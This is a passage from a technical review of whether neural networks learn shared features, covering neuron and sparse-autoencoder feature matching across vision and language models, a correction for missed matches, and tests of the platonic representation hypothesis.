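| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The number of matches grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.68, so a network with ten times as many neurons has nearly five times as many matches, and the share of neurons with a match falls by about half. Comparisons between different families of language models, and between image generators and other vision models, gave exponents from about 0.5 to 0.7. When the researchers scrambled the inputs so that the two networks' activations no longer corresponded, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, with no clear trend.

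The result also shows that the share of neurons that match depends heavily on the matching rule. For Pythia-160M, Dravid and colleagues match 8.6% of neurons, almost seven times the share that Gurnee and colleagues call universal. Dravid and colleagues' rule is looser because it sets no minimum correlation and compares only two networks at a time, but it is stricter in allowing each neuron only one partner. Only one of a group of near-duplicates can therefore match a given neuron in the other network, and Gurnee and colleagues found near-duplicates to be common among universal neurons.

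To explain the trend, Dravid and colleagues propose a simple model based on superposition. Rank all features by importance, r = 1, 2, 3, …, and suppose that the value wᵣ of representing a feature cleanly falls off as r^(−β), with β > 1. Let sᵣ measure how well a single neuron isolates feature r from all the others. A network with N neurons has a limited total amount of isolation, proportional to N, and training is taken to distribute it in the best way:

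maximise Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

The logarithm means that making a clean feature even cleaner brings less and less. At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any, so wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ) is constant. This gives

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for the r₀ most important features and zero for the rest. The sum of these values grows as r₀^β, so with a budget proportional to N, r₀ can grow only as N^(1/β). If a match between networks requires a feature to be cleanly isolated in both, the number of matches grows at this same rate. An exponent of 0.68 corresponds to β of about 1.5.

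In this model, most of a larger network's extra capacity goes into purifying features that are already fairly clean, and the rest makes somewhat rarer features clean enough to match. Dravid and colleagues found signs of both. Matched neurons became more selective with size on several indirect measures, and in larger Pythia models they responded more often to specialised text such as code and mathematics. One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B identified JavaScript almost perfectly in a collection of code in several languages, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than random selection. The model of extra capacity assumes that separately trained networks face the same ranked list of features, so it is not evidence for universality.

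As networks grow, the number of matches rises but the share of neurons that match falls. The number matters more when judging whether a second network has a given concept. The share falls because large networks have so many neurons, and they still share the features that small ones share. A feature's importance, which includes how common and useful it is, seems to be a better guide than the average match rate.

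### What recurs across 162 vision models

Neuron matching has little to say about the late layers of vision models, where Li and colleagues found few partners. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, avoided neurons altogether. They took 162 models and recorded each one's activations in the layer before the output, for 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. From these they computed a table S of similarities between all pairs of photographs and approximated it as

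S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a "dimension" that gives every photograph a weight. One might give high weights to animals, for instance, and another to red things. The researchers then paired the 50 dimensions of each model one-to-one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is the average squared cosine between its weights and those of its partners, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. It would be 1 if every model had an identical dimension.

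The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the method on a single model agree only to about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reach 64% of the practical maximum. About 80% of the models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter.

People who looked at the top photographs for a universal dimension could usually say what the photographs had in common. They judged 78% of the least universal dimensions to have no recognisable theme, compared with 4% of the most universal. Most universal dimensions grouped photographs by the kind of object, sometimes together with its appearance. Dimensions based purely on appearance, such as colour or texture, were no more common among the most universal dimensions than among the least. This does not contradict the early results, in which simple visual patterns recurred most, because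 curve detectors are in early layers and these dimensions come from the end of the network. At three earlier depths, universal dimensions were also easier to interpret, and their content became more conceptual with depth.

Mahner and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that would explain universality, and mostly found none. Universality, averaged over each model's dimensions, was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04) and with the number of parameters (0.08). Architecture made no significant difference among 64 models trained on the same classification task. Training on a much larger version of ImageNet also made no significant difference.

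Some of these null results are weak. One comparison of training objectives used only nine models, and its result was not statistically significant even though the objective accounted for an estimated 38% of the variance. Narrow training did make a difference. Among networks with the same architecture and images but different tasks, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the score of otherwise identical networks trained on varied objects. Almost any broad visual training seems to lead to the common dimensions, while training on a narrow task or a narrow set of images may not.

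Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques (a correlation of 0.74 across models) and people's judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). This supports the idea that the common dimensions reflect the structure of the visual world rather than the habits of engineers. But on average, the model-specific dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarity table as the universal ones did, so a large part of what each model represents is specific to that model.

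The study shows that networks can share a concept such as "animal" at a depth where few of their neurons correspond one-to-one. It does not strictly count shared features, because a dimension here is a pattern of similarities among photographs, which two networks could produce from different sets of directions. All the photographs also showed everyday objects, which favours dimensions based on kinds of object.

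### Whether neurons are the right thing to match

The rates of neuron matching may be low either because networks learn different features or because they learn similar features and spread them over neurons in different ways. For several years, most researchers would have favoured the second explanation. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and many groups turned to sparse autoencoders to find better units.

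In 2026 several groups challenged this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons in language models describe the computation as sparsely as SAE latents do. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. He also withdrew the standard illustration of superposition, which he and Olah had found in 2019, in which InceptionV1 seems to spread a car feature over dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron reads the combination, so there is no hidden car feature to recover. In November, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

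The question is still open. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used short written descriptions of neurons to predict whether each would be active in a passage. Their predictions were 95% accurate against random text, but they accept that some neurons respond to unrelated things. The results of Dravid and colleagues fit Cammarata's picture less well, because the neurons without a match in their vision models became harder to interpret as the models grew. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Cammarata's 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

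Even if most neurons each represent a single feature, most may not be universal. A neuron can be easy to interpret and still exist in only one network. Low matching rates would then be stronger evidence of real differences between networks, because researchers could no longer attribute them to choosing the wrong unit of analysis.

However, the networks might differ mostly in level of detail. Cammarata retrained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones have separate neurons for specific kinds. Matching neurons one to one would leave most of the specific car neurons unmatched, even though the smaller network clearly encodes cars. This matters for distillation, where the student is usually smaller than the teacher. The student's closest match to a teacher's sports car neuron may be a general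 car neuron, so the student would not necessarily have the narrower concept.

A fair comparison therefore has to allow one feature in one network to correspond to several in another, whether or not any features are spread over many neurons. If some are, the comparison also has to match directions in activation space, as studies of SAE latents try to do.

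## Matching sparse autoencoder features across language models

Researchers match SAE latents across language models much as Li and colleagues matched neurons across image classifiers:

1. Train an SAE on a layer of each model.
2. Run the same text through both models and record how strongly every latent fires on every token.
3. Correlate each latent of the first SAE with each latent of the second across all the tokens.
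4. For each latent of the first SAE, keep the highest correlation and the latent that produced it.

In symbols, the score of latent i is

ρᵢ = maxⱼ Σₜ (aᵢₜ − āᵢ)(bⱼₜ − b̄ⱼ) / √(Σₜ (aᵢₜ − āᵢ)² × Σₜ (bⱼₜ − b̄ⱼ)²)

where aᵢₜ is the activation of latent i in the first SAE on token t, bⱼₜ is the activation of latent j in the second, and a bar marks an average over tokens. The score compares activations because the two models' coordinates may be rotated relative to each other, in which case their raw decoder directions cannot be compared.

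Latents are zero on nearly all tokens, so the correlation mostly reflects how often two latents fire together. If two latents each fire on 1,000 tokens out of a million, always with the same strength, and share 800 of those tokens, their correlation is 0.80. If the second latent instead fires on all 1,000 of the first one's tokens and on 3,000 others, as a general car latent might when compared with a sports car latent, the correlation is 0.50. A middling score can therefore mean that two latents encode the same property imperfectly or that one is broader than the other.

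### Pythia and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, applied this procedure to two small language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Pythia is a transformer, which accesses earlier tokens directly, while Mamba updates a running summary of the text. Both were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, and use the same tokenizer. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24, then ran a million tokens of web text through both models. Each Pythia latent could be matched with a latent from any Mamba layer.

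The average best correlation was 0.74. To interpret this number, Wang and colleagues made three other comparisons:

| What they compared | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia model, from different SAE seeds | 0.81 |
| SAEs on two Pythia models trained from different seeds | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba | near 0 |

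Two sets of SAEs trained on the same model had an average correlation of only 0.81, so that is about the highest score the method could give two models with identical features. The average was 0.05 lower between two different Pythia models, and only another 0.02 lower between Pythia and Mamba. Over 30% of Pythia's latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a latent in Mamba. Matches tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a latent in Pythia's layer 6 usually matched one around Mamba's layer 12. The researchers repeated the experiment with a third architecture, RWKV, and reached the same conclusions.

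This is good evidence that architecture makes little difference to the features of small models trained on the same text, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for models trained on different text. The near-zero result for neurons also doesn't show how much of the 0.74 comes from choosing the best of 589,824 Mamba latents, because latents that fire on only a handful of tokens can coincide by chance, while neurons are rarely inactive for long.

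Wang and colleagues also examined a mechanism that completes repeated sequences. Both Mamba and the transformer tend to predict B after "A B … A". Replacing activations at chosen points showed that the two models use essentially the same algorithm, but Mamba stores the information about a token one position later than a transformer does.

A second early study, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used matching as a first step towards a different question, whether the matched latents are arranged alike. Its 2025 version covers eight pairs of models, including these four:

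| Models | Layers | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 6 and 12 | 32,768 each |
| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | 18 and 26 | 16,384 each |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 26 and 42 | 16,384 each |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B | 32 each | 65,536 and 32,768 |

For every pair of layers, the researchers matched latents by correlation and then compared their decoder directions using two measures that ignore rotation. One was a version of CCA that first discards minor directions. The other computed the distances between all the features in each model and checked whether they ranked in a similar order in both models. As a control, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the pairings and recomputed both scores. The matched features were arranged similarly in the middle layers of various models, including groups of related features, such as those for emotion words.

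But the researchers discarded many matches before computing these scores. They dropped latents that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept a pair only if the two latents shared a keyword among their five strongest tokens. They also removed cases in which several latents had the same partner. These filters are reasonable for studying how shared features are arranged, and the researchers report that dropping the punctuation latents raised the scores considerably. But because of the filtering, the scores are weak evidence of what proportion of a model's features are shared.

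### One dictionary for several models

Matching features after training fails when two SAEs split the same information into different features. Some researchers therefore train a single dictionary on several models at once, in which each latent is meant to encode the same property in every model.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three vision models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard image classifier called ViT. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share a list of 6,144 latents. At each training step, one randomly chosen model i encodes a batch of images, and the decoders of all three models try to rebuild their own model's activations from the result:

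loss = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZᵢDⱼ‖

Here Aⱼ holds model j's activations, Zᵢ the latent activations computed from model i, and Dⱼ the decoder for model j.

More than 1,000 of the latents fired about equally often in all three models. But when a latent fired in one model, it fired in all three on the same image patch only 27% to 34% of the time on average, depending on the model. For the hundred or so latents that contributed most to the reconstructions, the figure was 50% to 80%. Some latents fired only in DinoV2, including several for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes.

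The most detailed results for language models come from *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which trained one dictionary of 32,768 latents on four models from different developers, each with one to two billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. These models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers recorded activations only where a token ended at the same place in all four. Exactly 128 latents are active at a time. On average, half of the training steps select them using all four models jointly, and the other half select them for all four using one model chosen at random.

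The dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as four separate SAEs did. Ognev and colleagues then let each model choose its own 128 latents on 100,000 positions of new text, and counted a latent as used by a model if the model chose it at least 0.1% of the time:

| Models that use the latent | Latents | Share of the dictionary | Share of latents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
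| All four | 10,776 | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Two or three | 1,650 | 5.0% | 12.2% |
| One | 1,144 | 3.5% | 8.4% |
| None above the threshold | 19,190 | 58.6% | – |

Eight latents fall outside these groups. All four models share a third of the dictionary, or four fifths of the latents in regular use. On each token, the four models have an average of 59 of their 128 latents in common, and those 59 alone explain 72.5% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the full 128.

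Even the latents used by one model are mostly not unique to it. Ognev and colleagues took 66 latents that showed little or no correlation between models and checked how the other models' encoders responded before any selection. In 41 cases, another model responded. Only 24 latents, or 0.07% of the dictionary, were specific to one model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma.

It would be wrong to conclude that 99.9% of features are universal, because the training objective favours shared latents. In simplified form, with E as the reconstruction error, SharedSAE minimises

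(1/4) Σₘ E(model m rebuilt from its own latents) + (1/12) Σₘ≠ₙ E(model n rebuilt from model m's latents)

A latent for a feature that only Gemma has cannot help reconstruct the other three models' activations, yet it takes up one of the 128 places for all of them. A latent that is useful for all four models lowers every term of the loss. The dictionary will therefore tend to leave out features specific to one model, and we cannot tell from the counts above what it left out. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge the same bias in their method. Only 23% to 38% of their joint latents, depending on the model, had a clear match in an SAE trained on that model alone. When Ognev and colleagues removed the second term in a smaller run, the typical correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, so some of the agreement comes directly from training for it.

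A better test is to freeze the dictionary and add a model that wasn't used to build it. Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn, built the dictionary from the other three, and then trained only an encoder and decoder for the missing one. The frozen latents explained about 98% as much of the variance in its activations as its own SAE did. They also worked well for a model with a different architecture, Qwen3.5-2B, and for one from another developer, Hunyuan-1.8B. The bias towards shared latents can't explain this, because the new model didn't affect which latents the dictionary contains. But explained variance depends mostly on strong and frequent features, so a new model could lack many rare ones without lowering the figure much.

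*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result from a different design. The researchers mapped four language models into a common space, then trained one ordinary SAE there without labels showing which model each activation came from. Of the 32 latents active on each input, any two models shared about 24. A fifth model, which was not used to train the SAE, shared about as many. Since the common space already aligns the models, this result mainly shows that the alignment holds when an SAE decomposes the activations into individual latents.

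SharedSAE also gives some evidence about how the models use their shared latents. Descriptions written for a latent in one model generally fit it in the others. However, scores for how a latent affects a model's output correlated at only 0.48 between models, and the researchers conclude that the models are only partially aligned in function.

### Two SAEs on the same layer disagree

All of these comparisons assume that an SAE reveals a model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this assumption by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. The model, layer, data and data order were all the same.

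Because both SAEs describe the same activation space, their directions can be compared without any alignment. The researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and called a latent "shared" only if it met two conditions:

- both runs gave it the same partner, and
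- the cosine similarity with that partner was at least 0.7 in both.

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Only about 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. The share of latents with a partner rose slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no partner in any of the other eight.

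Many of the unmatched latents had good automatically written descriptions, although on average such descriptions fitted them less well than they fitted shared latents. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Any single SAE thus misses many features that people could recognise. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, whereas one would expect them to overlap more if SAEs were converging on a complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a list of the features the model actually uses.

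This undermines cross-model matching in two ways. First, failing to find a match for a feature no longer shows that the other model lacks it, since most latents in the Llama SAEs have no match even between SAEs trained on the same model. For separately trained SAEs, Ognev and colleagues found a median best correlation of 0.45 between different models and only 0.77 between two SAEs on a single model, Qwen3. Second, and more fundamentally, if a layer can be divided into features in many equally good ways, there may be no fact about how many features two models share.

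### How much of the instability is real

Several studies from 2026 suggest that the differences between SAEs trained with different seeds are less severe than they first appear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent, it estimated the probability that another SAE would contain a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This probability averaged about 0.75. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

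The gap between this 75% and Paulo and Belrose's 30% is probably due in part to dictionary size, since the Llama SAEs were eight times larger. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only decoder directions. Both teams found that the older type of SAE, which penalises activity in general, is much more stable than the TopK type, which allows a fixed number of active latents. In GPT-2, about 80% of the older type's latents were stable, but its reconstructions were less accurate.

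Individual unstable latents mattered little to the model's predictions. Removing them harmed predictions much less than removing stable latents, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their firing less often. The directions of unstable latents changed from seed to seed, but each SAE's unstable directions together covered much the same region of activation space. The researchers showed how this can happen using artificial data generated from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can cover a plane. In such cases, two models could share the whole region while their SAEs shared few latents.

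As a further control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Almost no latents were stable, although automatic descriptions still fitted many of the latents well. Reproducibility is therefore better evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned than a convincing description is.

Some of the disagreement also comes from too little training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a match. For a TopK-style SAE, 2.2% of latents matched after training on 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible latents. The match rates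 may be too high for SAEs with independent seeds. Of three matched pairs the paper gives as examples, two have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights.

The most ambitious reply to the objection is a theory. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, suppose that a model's activations really are sums of a few directions from a fixed list, and ask what follows. They prove that, if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, this list is essentially unique: any shorter list that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for a single input. They also prove that an SAE too small to hold the whole list will still recover its most common members. If pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is active, an SAE with m latents recovers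 the feature whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …)

where the features are numbered from most to least common and C is a constant. In words, a feature must be common compared with all the features that don't fit into the dictionary put together. This guarantee is weak for rare features. If frequencies fall off with the square of the rank, the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, although far more were recoverable in simulations.

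On this account, SAEs can learn different rare features and still learn the same common ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors for uses such as search, training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while principal components, a standard alternative, shared at most 15%. Larger SAEs also separated concepts that smaller ones combined. One latent in a small SAE fired on both mathematical transformations and the Transformers toys and films, while the largest SAE had separate latents for these.

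These results fit the theory but do not prove that atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues did not match features between their two models, so the results show stability within each model, not universality. They do make it more plausible that there are definite features for two models to share.

### Common features match more often

How often a latent fires is the most consistent predictor of whether it has a match. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the latents that fired most often were the ones that recurred in all nine SAEs, and the rarest tended to appear in only one, though some unmatched latents fired often. In GPT-2, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Peng and colleagues also found that more common features were more likely to persist in larger SAEs and to appear in SAEs trained on different text. Rare latents can still match very well.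 Ognev and colleagues list several that fire on fewer than 100 of 100,000 tokens, including one for the word "free", whose 15 strongest activations occur at the same places in the text in all four models.

The evidence about abstraction is mixed. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how complex each latent was. Latents with correlations near 1 were mostly simple and responded to particular words, prefixes or punctuation marks. Complex latents typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below about 0.2 usually had no clear meaning. Gerasimov and colleagues found something close to the reverse. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings.

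The two studies measure different things, which may explain the conflict. Two latents for legal argument could fire on the same passages but most strongly on different ones, which would lower their correlation even if they encode the same concept. Comparing directions within one model avoids that problem. Complexity made less difference when Wang and colleagues compared two sets of SAEs on the same model than when they compared different models. This suggests that models differ more in their complex features than in their simple ones, and that the SAEs don't explain the whole effect.

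Language models can share abstract concepts. Ognev and colleagues searched their dictionary for 13 families of concepts known from earlier work. They accepted a latent only if it responded to the concept in all four models and the new text that activated it most strongly also matched the concept. Most candidates failed, but the few that passed included latents for both positive and negative evaluation, one of which worked in two languages.

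### Correcting for missed matches

If matching often misses true counterparts, the observed match rate understates how many features two models share. A standard correction from medical testing applies. Let p be the true share of features in one model that have a counterpart in the other. Suppose the procedure detects a true counterpart with probability s and reports a false match with probability f when there is none. The observed match rate m is then

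m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Paulo and Belrose's result for Llama suggests s = 0.30, because every real feature of a model has a counterpart in the same model and the procedure found 30% of them. Suppose also that f = 0.02 and m = 0.20, which are illustrative values not taken from any study. The implied true rate is then 0.18/0.28, or about 0.64, more than three times the observed rate.

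The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Inputs | Implied true rate |
|---|---|
| s = 0.30, f = 0.02, m = 0.20 | 0.64 |
| s = 0.42, as for Pythia-160M | 0.45 |
| s = 0.75, as for GPT-2 | 0.25 |
| s = 0.20 | 1.00 |
| f = 0.10 | 0.50 |

If s is below 0.20, the formula gives an impossible rate above 1, which would mean the inputs are inconsistent. So s must be measured with the same kind of SAE, dictionary size and matching rule as m. The 30% figure does not strictly meet this condition because it comes from comparing directions, while studies of different models have to compare activations. A sound study would train at least two SAEs on each model and match their features the same way within and between models.

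Even then, detection may be harder between models than within one, because the models may encode the same concept at different strengths or divide it into latents of different breadth. The true s is then lower than the measured one, which makes the corrected rate too low. Underestimating f makes the corrected rate too high. This can happen when f is estimated by shuffling one model's text, which measures how often latents match by chance but misses matches between different topics that occur together, such as a latent for hospitals and one for doctors.

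Some latents may also be artefacts that correspond to no feature. If artefacts match only at the false-match rate f, the result of 0.64 still holds, but as the share of *real* features that have a counterpart. If half the latents in an SAE were artefacts, the probability that a randomly chosen latent has a counterpart would be 0.32.

The assumption most likely to fail is that s is the same for every feature. Suppose that half of a model's features are common and half are rare, and that matching detects 55% of true counterparts for common features and 5% for rare ones. The average is still 0.30. With f = 0.02 and m = 0.20 as before, the true rate is 0.34 if no rare feature has a counterpart and 0.81 if all of them do. It is hard to tell these cases apart from the observed match rate, because matching detects so few of the counterparts that rare features have. Since common features are easier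 to detect and probably more widely shared, the simple correction is more likely to overestimate the true rate than underestimate it.

The same quantities apply to a search for one particular concept. If the probability that a second model has the concept is initially 0.64, finding a match raises it to 0.96. Failing to find a match lowers it only to 0.56, because the procedure misses 70% of the counterparts that exist. So if an SAE on a student network has no latent for one of the teacher's concepts, this is only weak evidence that the student lacks the concept.

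## The platonic representation hypothesis and its tests

Matching features one at a time misses many true counterparts, so it leaves a lot of uncertainty about how much two models share. Other researchers compare whole representations to test whether they grow more alike as models become more capable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim in this area, that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even when they have different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text).

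Huh and colleagues use "a statistical model of reality" to mean a representation of the joint probabilities of events in the world. A photograph of a cat on a sofa and the sentence "a cat is on the sofa" both record the same event. In their view, a network that learns enough from either images or text ends up representing the events behind them. The hypothesis's name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects on a wall. In this analogy, training data are the shadows, and larger networks with more varied training are supposed to get closer to representing the real objects.

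### The two original experiments

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with each other. They tested each model's representation on 19 image-classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. They grouped the models by performance and measured mKNN within each group, using 1,000 photographs of scenes and k = 10. Models that solved more tasks shared more neighbours with each other, while the representations of weak models varied more.

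However, the strong and weak models also differed in their training images. Forty-nine of the 78 were small networks of the same design, and 47 of these were each trained on a different set of realistic or synthetic images. A network trained only on synthetic patterns will probably classify photographs badly and also represent them in an unusual way, so differences in training images may explain part of the trend.

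The other experiment compared vision models with language models. Because the two have no inputs in common, it used 1,024 images from Wikipedia paired with their captions. The vision model processed each image, the language model processed its caption, and mKNN measured how much the image's ten nearest neighbors overlapped with the caption's. Huh and colleagues computed this score for every pair of layers and reported the highest. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and the vision models from five, including DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

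Language models that predicted web text better had higher scores, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also scored higher. CLIP scored highest, and fine-tuning it to classify images lowered its score.

But the scores reached only 0.16. A score of 0.16 means that, on average, 1.6 of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also among its caption's ten nearest. This is about 16 times the chance level for a single pair of layers, but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is mostly noise or a sign of large differences.

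The results also depend on the choice of score. Huh and colleagues began with CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of one modality. They switched to mKNN because CKA also depends on how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and there may be no reason for those similarities to match across networks. This argument is sensible, but it means the published evidence concerns only neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists the restriction to neighbour overlap among the unsolved puzzles about the hypothesis.

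### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes:

- Many tasks. Every training example and every task rules out some representations. Fewer representations work for 1,000 tasks than for ten, so general-purpose models have fewer options. Predicting the next token counts as many tasks at once.
- Large capacity. If there is a best representation, a small network may be unable to express it, and different small networks will then end up with different substitutes. Large networks are more likely to be able to express it.
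- Preference for simple solutions. A large network could also solve its tasks in many needlessly complicated ways. Deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and the tendency may get stronger with size.

The argument depends heavily on the preference for simplicity. Tasks constrain a network's outputs, but Braun and colleagues showed with their elephant example that fixed outputs can leave the hidden representation almost unconstrained. Huh and colleagues accept that networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, so something besides the task has to make the representations alike. Their experiments do not separate the three causes, since more capable models usually have both more parameters and more training data.

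For one type of network, they also derive what the shared representation would be. Imagine a world that consists of a sequence of separate events, each with exactly one image and one caption. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. It assigns each observation a vector, so that the dot product of two vectors is high if the observations probably belong together. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best vectors satisfy

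f(a) · f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ) + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. The logarithm, known as pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If cats and sofas each make up 10% of observations, chance alone would make them 1% of nearby pairs. If they actually make up 3%, their PMI is log 3, or about 1.1.

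Each event has exactly one image and one caption, so two images occur together as often as their captions do. A learner that sees only images and one that sees only text therefore arrive at the same dot products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels out in the distances, so all distances match and the two representations share every feature.

Huh and colleagues illustrate this with colours. They calculated the PMI of pixel colours that occur near each other in small photographs, and took the representations of 20 colour words from two language models. Both gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, which also resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour differences.

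Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and captions don't correspond one to one. A photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, nor can a sentence fully convey a total solar eclipse. They suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which two networks align only up to a limit set by their capacity and by the information their inputs share. They found that more detailed captions raised alignment scores, which supports this. They also concede that robotics shows no comparable convergence so far, and that systems built for one narrow purpose may never converge. Some of the convergence may also come from researchers, who tend to aim for human-like performance and choose designs that suit the available hardware.

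Researchers also disagree about what networks are supposed to converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the platonic explanation. It objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. Using PMI as the target partly answers this objection, because a network's dot products can approach a table of PMI values. But Huh and colleagues offer PMI as only one candidate for the target, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out that there is still no consensus on the right one.

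### Calibration and the Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison between images and captions with calibrated scores, which correct for the similarity that wide and deep models show by chance. They used the same 1,024 pairs of images and captions, with 12 language models and 17 vision models, and checked how closely each score followed the capability of the language model:

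| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Raw CKA thus rose fairly steadily with capability, which is compatible with Huh and colleagues seeing only a weak trend, since a steady rise can be small. Calibration removed most of that pattern but hardly changed the trend in mKNN. A version of CKA that depends only on distances between nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration. Inputs apparently tend to have the same neighbours across models, but not the same distances to them.

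From this, Gröger and colleagues derive the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge to "shared local neighborhood relationships" but not necessarily to a shared overall arrangement. They describe it as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis, because a shared overall arrangement would imply shared neighbours, but not the other way round. Videos gave similar results. Neighbour agreement between video and language models rose with the size of the language model, but only for the two largest of four video models.

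Calibrating the highest of many layer scores can itself remove a trend in CKA if the highest chance level rises quickly with model size, and Shi and colleagues found that this matters in practice. The table gives the average rank correlation between CKA and language-model size within four families:

| Family | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
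| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

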